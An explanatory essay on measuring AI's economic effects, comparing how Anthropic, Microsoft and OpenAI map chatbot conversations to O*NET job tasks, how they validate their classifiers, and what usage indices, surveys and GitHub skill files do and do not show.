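Benchmarks usually supply the information that a worker would have to find or already know. This must explain some of the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work, but Epoch gave its models a new hire's context and they still fell short. They lacked judgment about what to do with the information. Mercor's accountants, by contrast, lost the familiarity with a company that normally makes them good at the job. Taking context out of a test may therefore hurt people more than models, and make models look better relative to people than they would in an office.

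Work that is 65 percent right can still help, but someone has to find and fix the other 35 percent. In one small example of this, freelancers who handed tasks over to AI ended up slower. Epoch's chart-making task shows that the benefit can arrive quite suddenly once a model's work is usually acceptable on the first try. Hong and colleagues expect the economic impact to grow as models reach that point on more tasks.

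**Training towards tests.** Developers can raise a model's score by training it on material similar to the test, without making it equally good at other work. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student to pass the SAT. Such training would explain why two models with the same index score differ so much on unfamiliar tasks. But the models might also have different strengths, as Astra and Fable did in mathematics and software, and the Epoch results don't show which explanation is right.

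Most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues. This slow adoption is probably the most important explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and national statistics. If a fifth of all workers use AI for a tenth of their hours and do that part twice as fast, total working time falls by only 1 percent, however well the models score. Slow adoption cannot explain Epoch's results, though, since Epoch was trying to use the models.

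People with access to the same AI technology can differ widely in how much they use it. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studies Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. In June, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many AI output tokens as in November 2025. Token counts don't measure how much legal work was done, and employees of an AI company have unusual skills and incentives. Still, the gap in use between OpenAI and elsewhere suggests that many firms could do more with the models they already have.

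Price also limits adoption. Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks already don't justify the cost of Claude Fable 5.2, and they expect AI's impact to become even more uneven across the economy. If they are right, a higher benchmark score on routine office work may change little, because a cheaper model was already good enough for it.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, that economic transformation depends on agents passing thresholds in how well they coordinate, not on individual skill alone. The studies in this section mostly give one agent one assignment, so they would not detect such a threshold. If poor coordination is what holds AI back, scores could keep rising for some time with little visible economic effect, and the effect could then come quickly without an unusual jump in scores.

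## Assigning chatbot conversations to job tasks

An expert writes each benchmark item for a particular occupation, but a chatbot conversation has no occupation label, so a model has to match it to the job task or work activity it resembles. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a method for doing this, and the three methods can classify the same conversation differently.

Suppose a student pastes a statistics exercise with 20 test scores into a chatbot, asks for a 95 percent confidence interval, and then asks what the interval means. The chatbot calculates the interval and explains it. This conversation could be classified as a statistician's task, as teaching by the AI, or as not work.

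### How Anthropic samples and groups conversations

The first Anthropic Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans and left out business customers. The conversations all came from a single week, December 16 to 23, 2024. The week before Christmas may not have been typical. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, and in its 2026 data the share of personal use rises from about 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent on weekends.

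To avoid having staff read users' conversations, the company built a system called Clio, which *Clio* (2024) compares to Google Trends because it reports only broad patterns. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, outlines the main stages:

1. A model notes something about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
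2. The system groups similar notes into clusters and discards clusters with few conversations or users.
3. A model writes a summary of each cluster.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

The Economic Index uses O*NET tasks in place of the clusters. O*NET has too many task statements for the model to process at once, so Handa and colleagues first arranged them in a tree. They turned each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used these lists to group the statements into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude then proposed broader tasks for each neighborhood, merged duplicates and assigned every statement to the broader task that fit best. The tree has 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O*NET tasks at the bottom. It is separate from O*NET's own hierarchy of work activities.

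### From a conversation to an occupation

Each conversation then goes through four steps:

1. **Screening.** A small Claude model answers yes or no to whether the conversation "possibly" involves an occupational task.
2. **Descent.** Claude picks the top-level task that best describes what the assistant did, then a middle-level task under it, then a single O*NET task.
3. **Minimum size.** The researchers drop any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. This protects privacy and removes some noise.
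4. **Roll-up.** They add up the conversations under each occupation's tasks.

Searching the task tree from the top down saves a lot of computing, but Claude can't correct a wrong choice of branch near the top. If it puts the student's exercise in a branch about education, it can't match the exercise to the statistician's tasks, which are in another branch.

When the same task appears under several occupations, each occupation gets an equal share of the task's conversations. If 100 conversations matched the parent-volunteer task listed for both kindergarten and elementary school teachers, each occupation would get 50, even though the United States has far more elementary teachers.

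The equal split doesn't help with tasks that are nearly the same but worded differently. Handa and colleagues point to two statements about computer faults, one on diagnosing and resolving system problems and the other on initial debugging. A conversation about a crashing program could fit either, but Claude assigns it to only one. A small difference in wording can therefore change which occupation the conversation is counted under.

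### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic also labels how people work with Claude. A model chooses the most frequent of five patterns in a conversation, and the researchers sort the patterns into automation, where Claude does the task, and augmentation, where it helps a person do it:

| Pattern | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task with little further interaction | Automation |
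| Feedback loop | The user reports results, such as error messages, until the work succeeds | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine the work together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user wants an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to check their own work | Augmentation |

The student's first request is directive and the second is learning, so the label depends on which pattern the model rates as more frequent. The conversation will probably count as augmentation if the student asks two follow-up questions about what the interval means, but it will count as automation if the student copies down the answer and leaves.

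The automation and augmentation labels describe the conversation, not its effect on anyone's job. A programmer who spends an afternoon pasting error messages into Claude counts as automating, even though they are working the whole time. Handa and colleagues also note that users may edit Claude's output after leaving the chat, which would make the true share of augmentation higher than the 57 percent they report.

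Blog writing could also appear to shift from augmentation to automation only because writers changed products. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, its programming agent, had one human prompt. Writers might edit just as much as before, but in a word processor where Anthropic can't see it.

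### Microsoft's method

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a representative sample, and users had rated the other half with a thumbs up or down. The Microsoft researchers matched the conversations to activities that many occupations share, because they wanted to estimate how useful AI could be in each occupation.

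They classified each conversation twice, once for what the user wanted to achieve and once for what the AI did:

1. GPT-4o summarizes the user's goal and the AI's action in the style of O*NET's intermediate work activities, with four rewordings of each.
2. Software ranks all 332 intermediate activities by how close their meaning is to the summaries.
3. GPT-4o goes down the ranking in batches of 20 and decides whether each activity matches.

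A conversation can match any number of activities, including none. The average conversation matched about three on the user's side and six on the AI's. Each conversation is divided equally among the activities it matches, so one with three matches adds a third of a conversation to each. This keeps conversations with many matches from counting for more. The activity share is an activity's fraction of the resulting total.

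Separating the user's activities from the AI's makes a large difference, because the two had nothing in common in 40 percent of conversations. For example, a user who asks for help with a broken computer is solving a technical problem, while the AI is giving technical support.

### The applicability score

Tomlinson and colleagues combine coverage, completion and scope into an AI applicability score for each occupation. On the user's side, the score is:

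applicability = sum over covered activities of (w × c × s)

- An activity is covered if its activity share is at least 0.05 percent.
- w is the activity's weight in the occupation. All the weights add up to 1.
- c is the completion rate, the share of conversations in which a model judges that the AI finished the user's task.
- s is the scope share, the share of conversations in which the AI showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity.

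Here is an invented occupation with three activities:

| Activity | Weight | Activity share | Completion | Scope share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write reports | 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Explain rules to clients | 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.108 |
| Inspect buildings | 0.2 | 0.01% | – | – | 0 |

The score is 0.308. It would be the same if report writing had a share of 0.06 percent, because usage above the threshold doesn't change the score. This makes the score less sensitive to some quirks of Copilot's user base, but an activity's contribution can jump from zero when its share rises from 0.04 to 0.06 percent.

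The weights come from O*NET's task ratings. Each task's weight is its relevance multiplied by 2 to the power of its importance, so a task rated 5 for importance counts four times as much as an equally relevant task rated 3. The researchers reasonably thought that treating the five-point scale as linear would compress the differences too much, but they didn't measure this.

The score for the AI's side uses the same formula, except that physical tasks add nothing to an activity's weight, since a chatbot can't do them. The published score is the average of the two scores.

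Ranking occupations by coverage alone gives an order similar to the full ranking, which also includes completion and scope (Kendall's tau of 0.88). Adding those two measures still changes some jobs' ranks, moving telemarketers from 69th place to 8th.

### OpenAI's method

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classifies single messages. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and drew one message from each. After another model had removed personal details, GPT-5 mini classified the message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. A message like "10 more" can't be understood without that context.

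The first step is to judge whether a message seems to be part of someone's work. OpenAI's published instructions give rewriting a complaint to human resources as an example of work and asking whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. A separate prompt sorts messages into asking for information or advice, doing a task, and expressing something.

The model also assigns each message to one of the 332 intermediate activities, or to "Ambiguous" if it lacks enough context. Chatterji and colleagues then group the results into O*NET's 41 general activities. They report shares separately for all messages and for the roughly 366,000 they classified as work.

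### The statistics exercise under each method

| | Anthropic (2025) | Microsoft (2025) | OpenAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model classifies | The conversation | The conversation, separately for user and AI | One message, with earlier ones as context |
| Whose activity | The assistant's | Both | The user's |
| Options | 19,530 tasks | 332 activities | 332 activities or "Ambiguous" |
| Labels | One | Any number | One |
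| Non-work | Included if it resembles a job task | Included if it matches an activity | Labeled, so that researchers can exclude it |
| Likely result | A statistician's or a teacher's task | User analyzes data or learns; AI explains and teaches | Non-work |

Under Anthropic's original method, the exercise would probably pass the screening, because calculating a confidence interval "possibly" involves an occupational task. Claude would then have to choose whether to match the calculation or the explanation to a job task. The 2026 version of the index also labels conversations as work, personal or coursework, so it could identify the exercise as coursework.

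Microsoft's method avoids this choice by matching each side of the conversation to work activities separately. The student's side might match analyzing data and keeping knowledge up to date, and the AI's side might match explaining technical details and teaching. The first prompt includes a question for GPT-4o about whether the user is a student doing homework, but Tomlinson and colleagues describe it as an unused remnant of early testing. The exercise would therefore contribute to the applicability scores of both statisticians and teachers.

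OpenAI's model would probably label the exercise as non-work, since homework isn't employment. Whether the model labels it "doing" or "asking" could depend on which message the researchers drew, because a request to calculate the interval is "doing," while a question about its meaning is "asking," much like OpenAI's example about correlation and causation. A market researcher might type the same question at work, and the model could easily label that as non-work too unless earlier messages mentioned the job.

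### How the teams checked their classifiers

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand. They found the assigned task acceptable in 95.3 percent of cases at the top level of the task hierarchy, 91.3 percent at the middle level and 86 percent at the level of O*NET tasks. In a similar check, they judged 90.7 percent of the labels for automation and augmentation patterns to be the best available. The reviewers saw Claude's answers before judging them, and several O*NET tasks may be acceptable for one conversation, so the 86 percent doesn't measure how often a person would have picked the same task as Claude. The sample may also differ from ordinary use, because it included only conversations on which users had submitted feedback, which Anthropic's privacy policy allows staff to read.

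In Microsoft's stricter check, three of the researchers independently labeled 195 conversations, 100 of which they had kept out of the tuning process. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On the 100 held-back conversations, kappa was about 0.51 between people and 0.40 between people and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90 percent, but this means little when almost none of the activities match a given conversation.

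The raters saw 20 candidate activities for each side of a conversation, all from the top 100 in the pipeline's ranking. The check therefore couldn't detect cases where the right activity ranked below the top 100.

Vague categories probably cause much of the disagreement. When GPT-5 labeled O*NET tasks by whether they require touching or moving people or objects, its kappa with two human annotators was 0.82 and 0.84. People and models can answer a clear question consistently, but the boundaries between work activities are often unclear.

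The other parts of the applicability score are less reliable. On the six-point scale for scope, people differed from each other by about one point on average, and from the model by slightly more. Random ratings would differ by 1.94 points. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a later study of the completion labels that found kappas of only 0.29 and 0.12 between people and the model, and 0.25 between people. Averages over many conversations are more reliable, and the average completion rates of activities correlated with users' thumbs-up rates at above 0.75.

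OpenAI compared its classifiers' labels with human judgments of conversations from WildChat, a public dataset whose users agreed to share their chats. Chatterji and colleagues say that the classifiers' labels correlate highly with people's. But Tomlinson and colleagues report that when labeling work activities, OpenAI's two human annotators had a kappa of just 0.27 with each other. With so little agreement between people, it is hard to say which label would be correct.

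Microsoft later applied its method to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller model and considered only the 20 highest-ranked activities, but it refers readers to the 2025 paper for validation. It found 1.68 activities per conversation on the user's side and 3.26 on the AI's, about half as many as before. The difference could come from the users, the model or the shorter list. The paper also gives two cut-offs for scope, "significant" in one place and "moderate" in another, so its scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

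### Choices that change the results

**The level of the categories.** Handa and colleagues repeated their analysis on a partly different sample of 2.8 million conversations, this time assigning whole clusters of similar conversations to O*NET tasks. The table shows the lowest correlations between the two sets of results, across several cluster sizes:

| Level | Correlation of shares | Correlation of ranks |
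|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Individual occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| O*NET tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The claim that people use Claude more for computing than for healthcare would hold under either method, but a list of the ten most common tasks might change. The 0.95 figure shows that the two analyses agree, but both rely on Claude and could contain the same mistakes.

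Anthropic uses a prompt about what the assistant did, while OpenAI's method is meant to identify what the user is doing. A question about diet could therefore count as giving advice in Anthropic's index and as getting information in OpenAI's. However, OpenAI's model put 9.2 percent of all messages under "Providing Consultation and Advice to Others," which sounds more like what ChatGPT was doing, so the model may not always have classified the user's activity.

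Whether a conversation can receive one task label or several seems to matter less for broad shares of usage. Handa and colleagues got similar results when they allowed up to three tasks per conversation. The choice should matter more for counts of how many activities people use AI for, because a minor part of a conversation appears in the data only if the model can record it alongside the main one.

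Including non-work messages changes how activities rank. In OpenAI's data, the general activity "Getting Information" ranks first among all messages, at 19.3 percent, but sixth among work messages, at 9.3 percent. Including them also affects comparisons with other measures. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) found that one of its measures of AI exposure correlated at 0.22 with activities' shares of work-related ChatGPT messages, but at about zero with their shares of all messages.

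Anthropic's original screening was much looser than OpenAI's work label, and 23 percent of the conversations it kept were not work. Handa and colleagues defend including them on the grounds that most still resembled occupational tasks. For example, a conversation in which someone plans their own meals matches a dietitian's task. Including them is reasonable for measuring which kinds of expertise people seek from AI, but not for measuring how much dietitians use it.

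Chatterji and colleagues report that programming accounts for 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations. The ChatGPT figure includes non-work messages, but that explains only part of the gap. About a third of the ChatGPT messages in their sample were work-related, so even if all the programming messages were among them, programming would make up less than 13 percent of work messages.

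Business accounts can supply a user's occupation, which a conversation may not reveal. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* uses the roles that ChatGPT Business users give at sign-up to sort their work messages into generic tasks, tasks from their own occupation and tasks from other occupations. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, similarly link message classifications to job titles at 973 organizations. With this information, an accountant who asks for help with a contract still counts as an accountant. But job titles are missing for some users, and the data cover only people whose employers pay for ChatGPT.

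Claude has to assign every conversation that passes Anthropic's screening to a task, so a conversation about making an omelette at home could count toward a cook's work. Microsoft's classifier can return no match. In the data from Counts and colleagues, roughly a third of conversations had either no recorded user activity or only rare ones, so an activity with 10 percent of the matched total would have less than 7 percent of all conversations. The model that labels automation and augmentation can also answer "None," and its instructions encourage it to do so often. The published shares of 57 and 43 percent add to 100, so they appear to leave those conversations out.

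The usage threshold can change a headline result more than any other choice. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated the share of US workers with at least half of their tasks, weighted by importance, represented in Copilot conversations. The result is about 0 percent if an activity needs 1 percent of usage to count, and about 100 percent if it needs only 0.01 percent.

Anthropic's minimum of 15 conversations has a similar effect, because more tasks would reach it in a larger sample even if nobody changed how they used Claude. Anthropic's finding that about 36 percent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks therefore depends partly on its sample size of a million conversations. Tomlinson and colleagues consider comparisons between occupations more meaningful than absolute scores, and their ranking of occupations changed little when they tried other thresholds.

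## What usage indices show and what distorts them

Anthropic published its first usage index in February 2025, and Microsoft and OpenAI released studies of their own chatbots later that year. In all three, people mostly used AI for work with text, information or code, and very rarely for work that involved handling physical objects. The companies report quite different proportions, partly because they have different customers and partly because they count different things.

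### Anthropic's results since 2025

In the first index, Handa and colleagues matched 37.2 percent of Claude conversations to computing and mathematical occupations, which account for about 4 percent of US jobs by Anthropic's figures. About 36 percent of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4 percent did in at least three-quarters.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) added data on geography and business customers. It compared countries by dividing each one's share of Claude usage by its share of the working-age population. Denmark later scored 2.1 on this index, meaning Danes used Claude about twice as much as expected from their share of that population. A use can be far above the global average in a country and still be rare there. Brazilians used Claude for translation and language learning about six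 times as much as the global average, according to Anthropic (2025), but software engineering was still the most common use in almost every country.

The business data came from Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Computing tasks made up 44 percent of API records in August 2025 and 46 percent in November.

Anthropic's January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, covered a week in November 2025. A million chat conversations involved more than 3,000 O*NET tasks, but the ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of conversations, and fixing software errors alone made up 6 percent. Computing's share of chat had fallen from a peak of 40 percent in March 2025 to 34 percent. Education's share rose from 9 to 15 percent over the year.

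The top ten tasks fell to 19 percent of chat conversations in February 2026, according to *Anthropic Economic Index report: Learning curves*. Everyday requests were growing, and programmers were moving their work from chat to the API.

The June 2026 report, the latest full edition, replaced one-week snapshots with continuous sampling and linked usage to a survey. It also classified the output of conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Explanations were the most common output (17 percent of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). About a sixth of conversations produced code or other technical work. That figure can't be compared with the earlier 34 percent, because a conversation about a computing task may produce only an explanation.

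### Where Microsoft and OpenAI differ

Tomlinson and colleagues found that Copilot users most often wanted to gather information or write something, while the AI most often provided information, wrote, taught or advised. Computing, office support and sales had some of the highest applicability scores. Usage beyond a small threshold doesn't affect these scores, so they could not have shown programming dominating as it does in Anthropic's data.

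Nearly 80 percent of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT fell into three groups: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. By mid-2025, more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. On Claude, work made up 46 percent of chat conversations in November 2025, coursework 19 percent and personal use 35 percent. Programming was far more common on Claude than on ChatGPT.

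The best comparison comes from two studies of scientists published a day apart in November 2026. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September. Data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7 percent of sessions in chat and Cowork and 48.1 percent in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages.

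The studies' methods could produce much of this difference, though scientists may also choose Claude for data work and ChatGPT for prose. A researcher who polishes an abstract over 30 messages adds 30 messages to OpenAI's data but might add only one session to Anthropic's. OpenAI also averaged across scientists, so a heavy user counted no more than a light one. In Anthropic's data, someone who runs Claude Code all day adds many sessions to the total. Neither study shows what scientists in general use AI for.

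### One company's customers

Anthropic's June survey shows that its users are far from representative of workers. About 30 percent of respondents were in computing and mathematical occupations, and women made up only 12 percent of the sample that Anthropic linked to usage data. The survey left out infrequent users, so the full customer base may be somewhat less skewed.

The customer base also affects comparisons between places. In the January report, the share of workers in computing occupations accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use per person among US states. A state could therefore rank low because it has few programmers, even if its nurses and teachers use AI as much as those elsewhere.

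### Conversations instead of hours or value

A usage index normally counts a two-minute question and an afternoon of work as one conversation each. In the June data, a conversation about building an app used more than three times the median number of tokens (units of text), and a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. The app conversation therefore involved at least 15 times as much computing work as the explanation but counted the same in the index.

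Weighting by tokens would cause other problems, because a short answer about a drug interaction can be worth more than a long table. Conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

Agents make conversation counts even less informative. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) counts hours instead and finds that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Counting hours captures long runs that a session count would miss, but an agent hour is not equivalent to an employee hour. Even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so some of those hours may produce work that nobody uses.

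### Chat, business software and agents

The same model looks like a different product depending on where Anthropic samples it. These figures are from November 2025:

| | Chat | Business API |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| User hands over the task with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Average time a person would need alone, as estimated by Claude | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Successful, as judged by Claude | 67% | 49% |

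Part of the contrast arises because a chat record is a whole conversation, while an API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. An agent that calls the model 100 times to finish one job produces 100 records that could be sampled, and Claude assesses each one without the context of the others.

A usage trend in one product can mislead when people move between products. Suppose 34 of 100 chat conversations are about computing, and 14 of those move to the API. Computing's share of chat then falls from 34 percent to 23 percent (20 of the remaining 86). Chat users would appear to have lost interest in computing, although nobody had changed what they use Claude for.

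### Shares that fall while use grows

Work's share of consumer ChatGPT messages fell from 47 percent to under 30 percent in about a year. Briefly's *ChatGPT mostly used for help with writing, research* reports that work messages grew steadily over that time, but personal messages grew faster. If the share falls from 47 to 30 percent, the number of work messages still rises as long as total messages grow by more than 57 percent (47/30 ≈ 1.57). The study also excluded business plans, so it would have stopped counting employees who moved to accounts their companies bought.

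### Guessing who the user is

Much of the Claude activity listed under educators' occupations comes from students. Anthropic attributes most education conversations to help with coursework and review, and to preparing teaching materials, so the rise in education's share of conversations did not come mainly from teachers.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* shows that inferring a user's job from the task often fails, even for people at work. Of more than 800,000 work messages from ChatGPT Business users, 61.5 percent were generic, 21.8 percent were specific to the user's own occupation and 16.8 percent were specific to another. The inference would have been wrong for at least 43.5 percent of the occupation-specific messages overall and 77 percent of those from customer service staff.

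Some of this crossover may come from the way O*NET divides work. Of the marketers' messages that resembled customer service work, 70.8 percent matched "Discuss goods or services information with customers or patrons." Many of those could be ordinary product copy, which is a marketer's own job. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) points out that the researchers also can't tell whether AI led people into new work or helped with duties they already had.

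### Changes in the measurement itself

Between August and November 2025, automation fell from 49 to 45 percent of Claude chats, and augmentation rose from 47 to 52 percent. Over the same months, Anthropic added features such as file creation and memory, and switched the model that labels the conversations from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says changing the labeling model tends to have modest effects, but even a modest effect could account for a shift of four or five points. Labeling one set of old conversations with both models would show how much of the shift came from the new labeling model rather than from a change in usage.

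Usage also varies with the time of year. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic used to sample only one week at a time, and a sample from that week would have made AI use among tax preparers look much higher than it normally is.

### How Anthropic estimates success and time saved

The January report introduced an estimate of task success, for which Claude reads each sampled conversation and judges whether Claude had completed the task. To check this and its other new measures, Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a researcher's on a small set of chats that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic examples. Claude's answers to a simple question about success matched the human ratings better than its answers to a detailed one.

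Anthropic calls the measures directionally accurate, not exact, and the main text does not report how often Claude's ratings match a researcher's. Even perfect agreement would not show that the work succeeded, because both would be judging from the same transcript, without seeing what happened afterward. If Claude drafts a lease that looks fine and a court later throws out a clause, the conversation still counts as a success.

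Claude also estimates how long a competent professional would need to do the task alone and how long the user took with Claude's help. The speed-up is the first number divided by the second. The averages for chat were 3.1 hours and about 15 minutes, a ratio of roughly 12. Anthropic's earlier work found that Claude's time estimates correlate with actual times for software engineering tasks, but the estimates for most O*NET tasks have not been checked this way.

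GDPval estimated speed-ups of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5, a model of about the same age, when it included expert review and failed drafts. Anthropic's data leaves out any checking that users do after they close the chat, so its speed-ups probably overstate the time saved on finished work.

Anthropic used the speed-ups to estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labor productivity growth for a decade. Multiplying each task's time savings by its success rate lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for the API.

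The 1.8-point estimate depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Anthropic counted speed-ups only for tasks with at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million and assumed that AI had no effect on the rest. With a minimum of 15 conversations, the estimate would have been about 5 points. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it chose the higher threshold because that threshold reproduced the 1.8 points from an earlier, smaller sample, so the match between the two estimates is not evidence that either is right.

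### What usage says about competence

How often people use a model for a task is not good evidence of how well the model does it. People try a chatbot because trying takes little effort, and they may keep using it for work it does badly if the mistakes are hard to see. In the November 2025 data, Claude judged that it had succeeded at 61 percent of software development requests, compared with 78 percent of requests about managing everyday life, yet software was still the most common use. Programmers can run the code, find the error and ask again, so a model that often fails can still save them time.

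People also leave AI out of work it might do well. The scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked coming up with ideas and hypotheses first in importance. This work takes up an estimated 7.1 percent of researchers' time, but it was the main activity in only 4.2 percent of chat and Cowork sessions. Anthropic suggests that some scientists want to have their own ideas, that some consider AI too limited, and that ideas may come up in sessions labeled as another activity. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a version of the product for researchers, the share was 8 percent.

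Success rates in usage data have a selection problem, which Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose a model can do 50 of an occupation's 100 assignments. If users have a good sense of which ones, they might bring it 45 that it can do and 15 that it can't. Its success rate would be 75 percent, although it can do only half the assignments. A better model might not raise the rate, because users would start bringing harder assignments.

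This also makes it difficult to measure how long a task a model can handle. In the API data, estimated success fell from about 60 percent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 percent for those taking five hours or more, crossing 50 percent at 3.5 hours. In chat, estimated success fell so gradually that Anthropic had to extrapolate to 19 hours to reach 50 percent. Chat users can correct the model along the way, so the 19-hour figure reflects what a person and a model achieve together, and only on tasks that users thought worth trying.

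Usage and capability tend to go together. In the study of scientists, the tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's capability ratings appeared about twice as often in chat and Cowork as the time researchers spend on them would predict, and four times as often in Claude Code. But this pattern is an average across many tasks and relies on Anthropic's own ratings, so someone still has to check a model's work to find out whether it is good at a particular task.

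### Combining usage with exposure

Anthropic has tried to turn usage data into a better measure of how much of a job AI can do. Its "effective AI coverage" is another time-weighted average of task scores, where each score is Claude's estimated success rate on the task, or zero if the task doesn't appear in Claude conversations.

Effective coverage weights each covered task by its share of a worker's time and by Claude's success rate, rather than counting tasks. If two covered tasks take up 60 percent of a worker's time and Claude succeeds at 70 percent of each, effective coverage is 42 percent. Data entry keyers score near the top although Claude conversations cover only two of their nine tasks, because one of those two, entering data from documents, fills most of their day. Microbiologists score lower than a task count would suggest, because the half of their tasks that is covered doesn't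 include the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

Radiologists also move up, because Claude gives itself high success ratings for interpreting images and writing reports. This does not show that Claude can do a radiologist's work. Some of the people asking about scans are probably patients or students, and the success rate multiplied by radiologists' working time is only Claude's own rating of whether it read the scans correctly.

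The January report also updates the first index's headline figure, the share of occupations with Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks. Combining data from all reports so far raises it from 36 to 49 percent. Because the new figure combines samples, it can rise as more are added even if use stays the same, and it cannot fall.

A related Anthropic measure, observed exposure, gives more weight to automated use and is much lower for most jobs. According to Lee and colleagues, scores range from 0 to 0.75, but the median rounds to zero and three-quarters of occupations score about 0.10 or less. The median occupation scores 0.52 on the broadest exposure measure from Eloundou and colleagues. Some of the gap between the two measures is surely unused potential, which is how the gap is often read, but some comes from tasks too rare to appear in Anthropic's sample, from people who use other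 companies' models, and from tasks labeled as more exposed than they are.

### Agent instructions on GitHub

Lee and colleagues looked for stronger evidence that people had handed work over to AI. They used skill files, which are written instructions telling an agent how to do a particular job, such as preparing a weekly sales report. Programmers often share these files on GitHub. Writing one takes more commitment than typing a question into a chatbot.

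The researchers started with about 3.8 million files, of which they could retrieve roughly half. After removing files with missing instructions or very short descriptions, files not in English, duplicates and files that GPT-4o mini judged unrelated to work, they had 887,568. Software then measured how close every file's description was in meaning to every O*NET task. The index for an occupation is:

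index = sum over tasks of (importance weight × average similarity to all skill files)

Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. Management analysts and technical writers were near the top, while roofers and dentists were near the bottom. The index had a rank correlation of 0.56 with a measure of what AI could technically learn to do, 0.47 with the broad exposure score and only 0.26 with Anthropic's observed exposure. Lee and colleagues conclude that people build agents where the technology is capable, and that the spread of chatbot use depends less on capability.

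The averaging step makes that conclusion doubtful. If 1,000 people had each published a skill file that matched a task perfectly, those files would add only about 0.001 to the task's score, because the score is an average over all 887,568 files. A task scores high mainly when its wording resembles that of a typical skill file, with words such as "analyze," "report" and "system." The index may measure how much an occupation's task statements resemble software instructions, whether or not anyone has automated the work. Counting the files that closely match each task would be a better test.

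The correlation with Claude usage may also be low because observed exposure rounds to zero for at least half of occupations. Their order is therefore tied or mostly noise, and no other measure could match it closely. Also, the "capability" measure is a set of ratings that Google's Gemini model gave to task descriptions without attempting any of the tasks.

Lee and colleagues also report that most occupations with high scores are not those that a well-known pre-ChatGPT study rated as likely to be automated. They base this on an overlap of 0.33, meaning that a third of the occupations in at least one of the two groups were in both. But if each group contains half of all occupations and the two are unrelated, a quarter of occupations will be in both groups and three-quarters in at least one, which also gives 0.33, so this overlap is no lower than chance would produce and doesn't show that the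 two measures are opposed.

The index falls as wages rise among occupations that require a master's degree or more, but rises with wages among other occupations. The paper suggests that highly paid professionals may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may be able to decide how fast to automate it. Task statements for surgeons and dentists are also full of anatomy, which few skill files mention. The result held on a separate collection of skill files from the AI company Manus, but that test used the same averaging method.

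### What workers report

Surveys can record things that a chat log can't, such as a person's job. In Anthropic's linked survey of about 9,700 users, managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for other tasks, so anyone who had only the usage data would have wrongly concluded that managers hardly use it.

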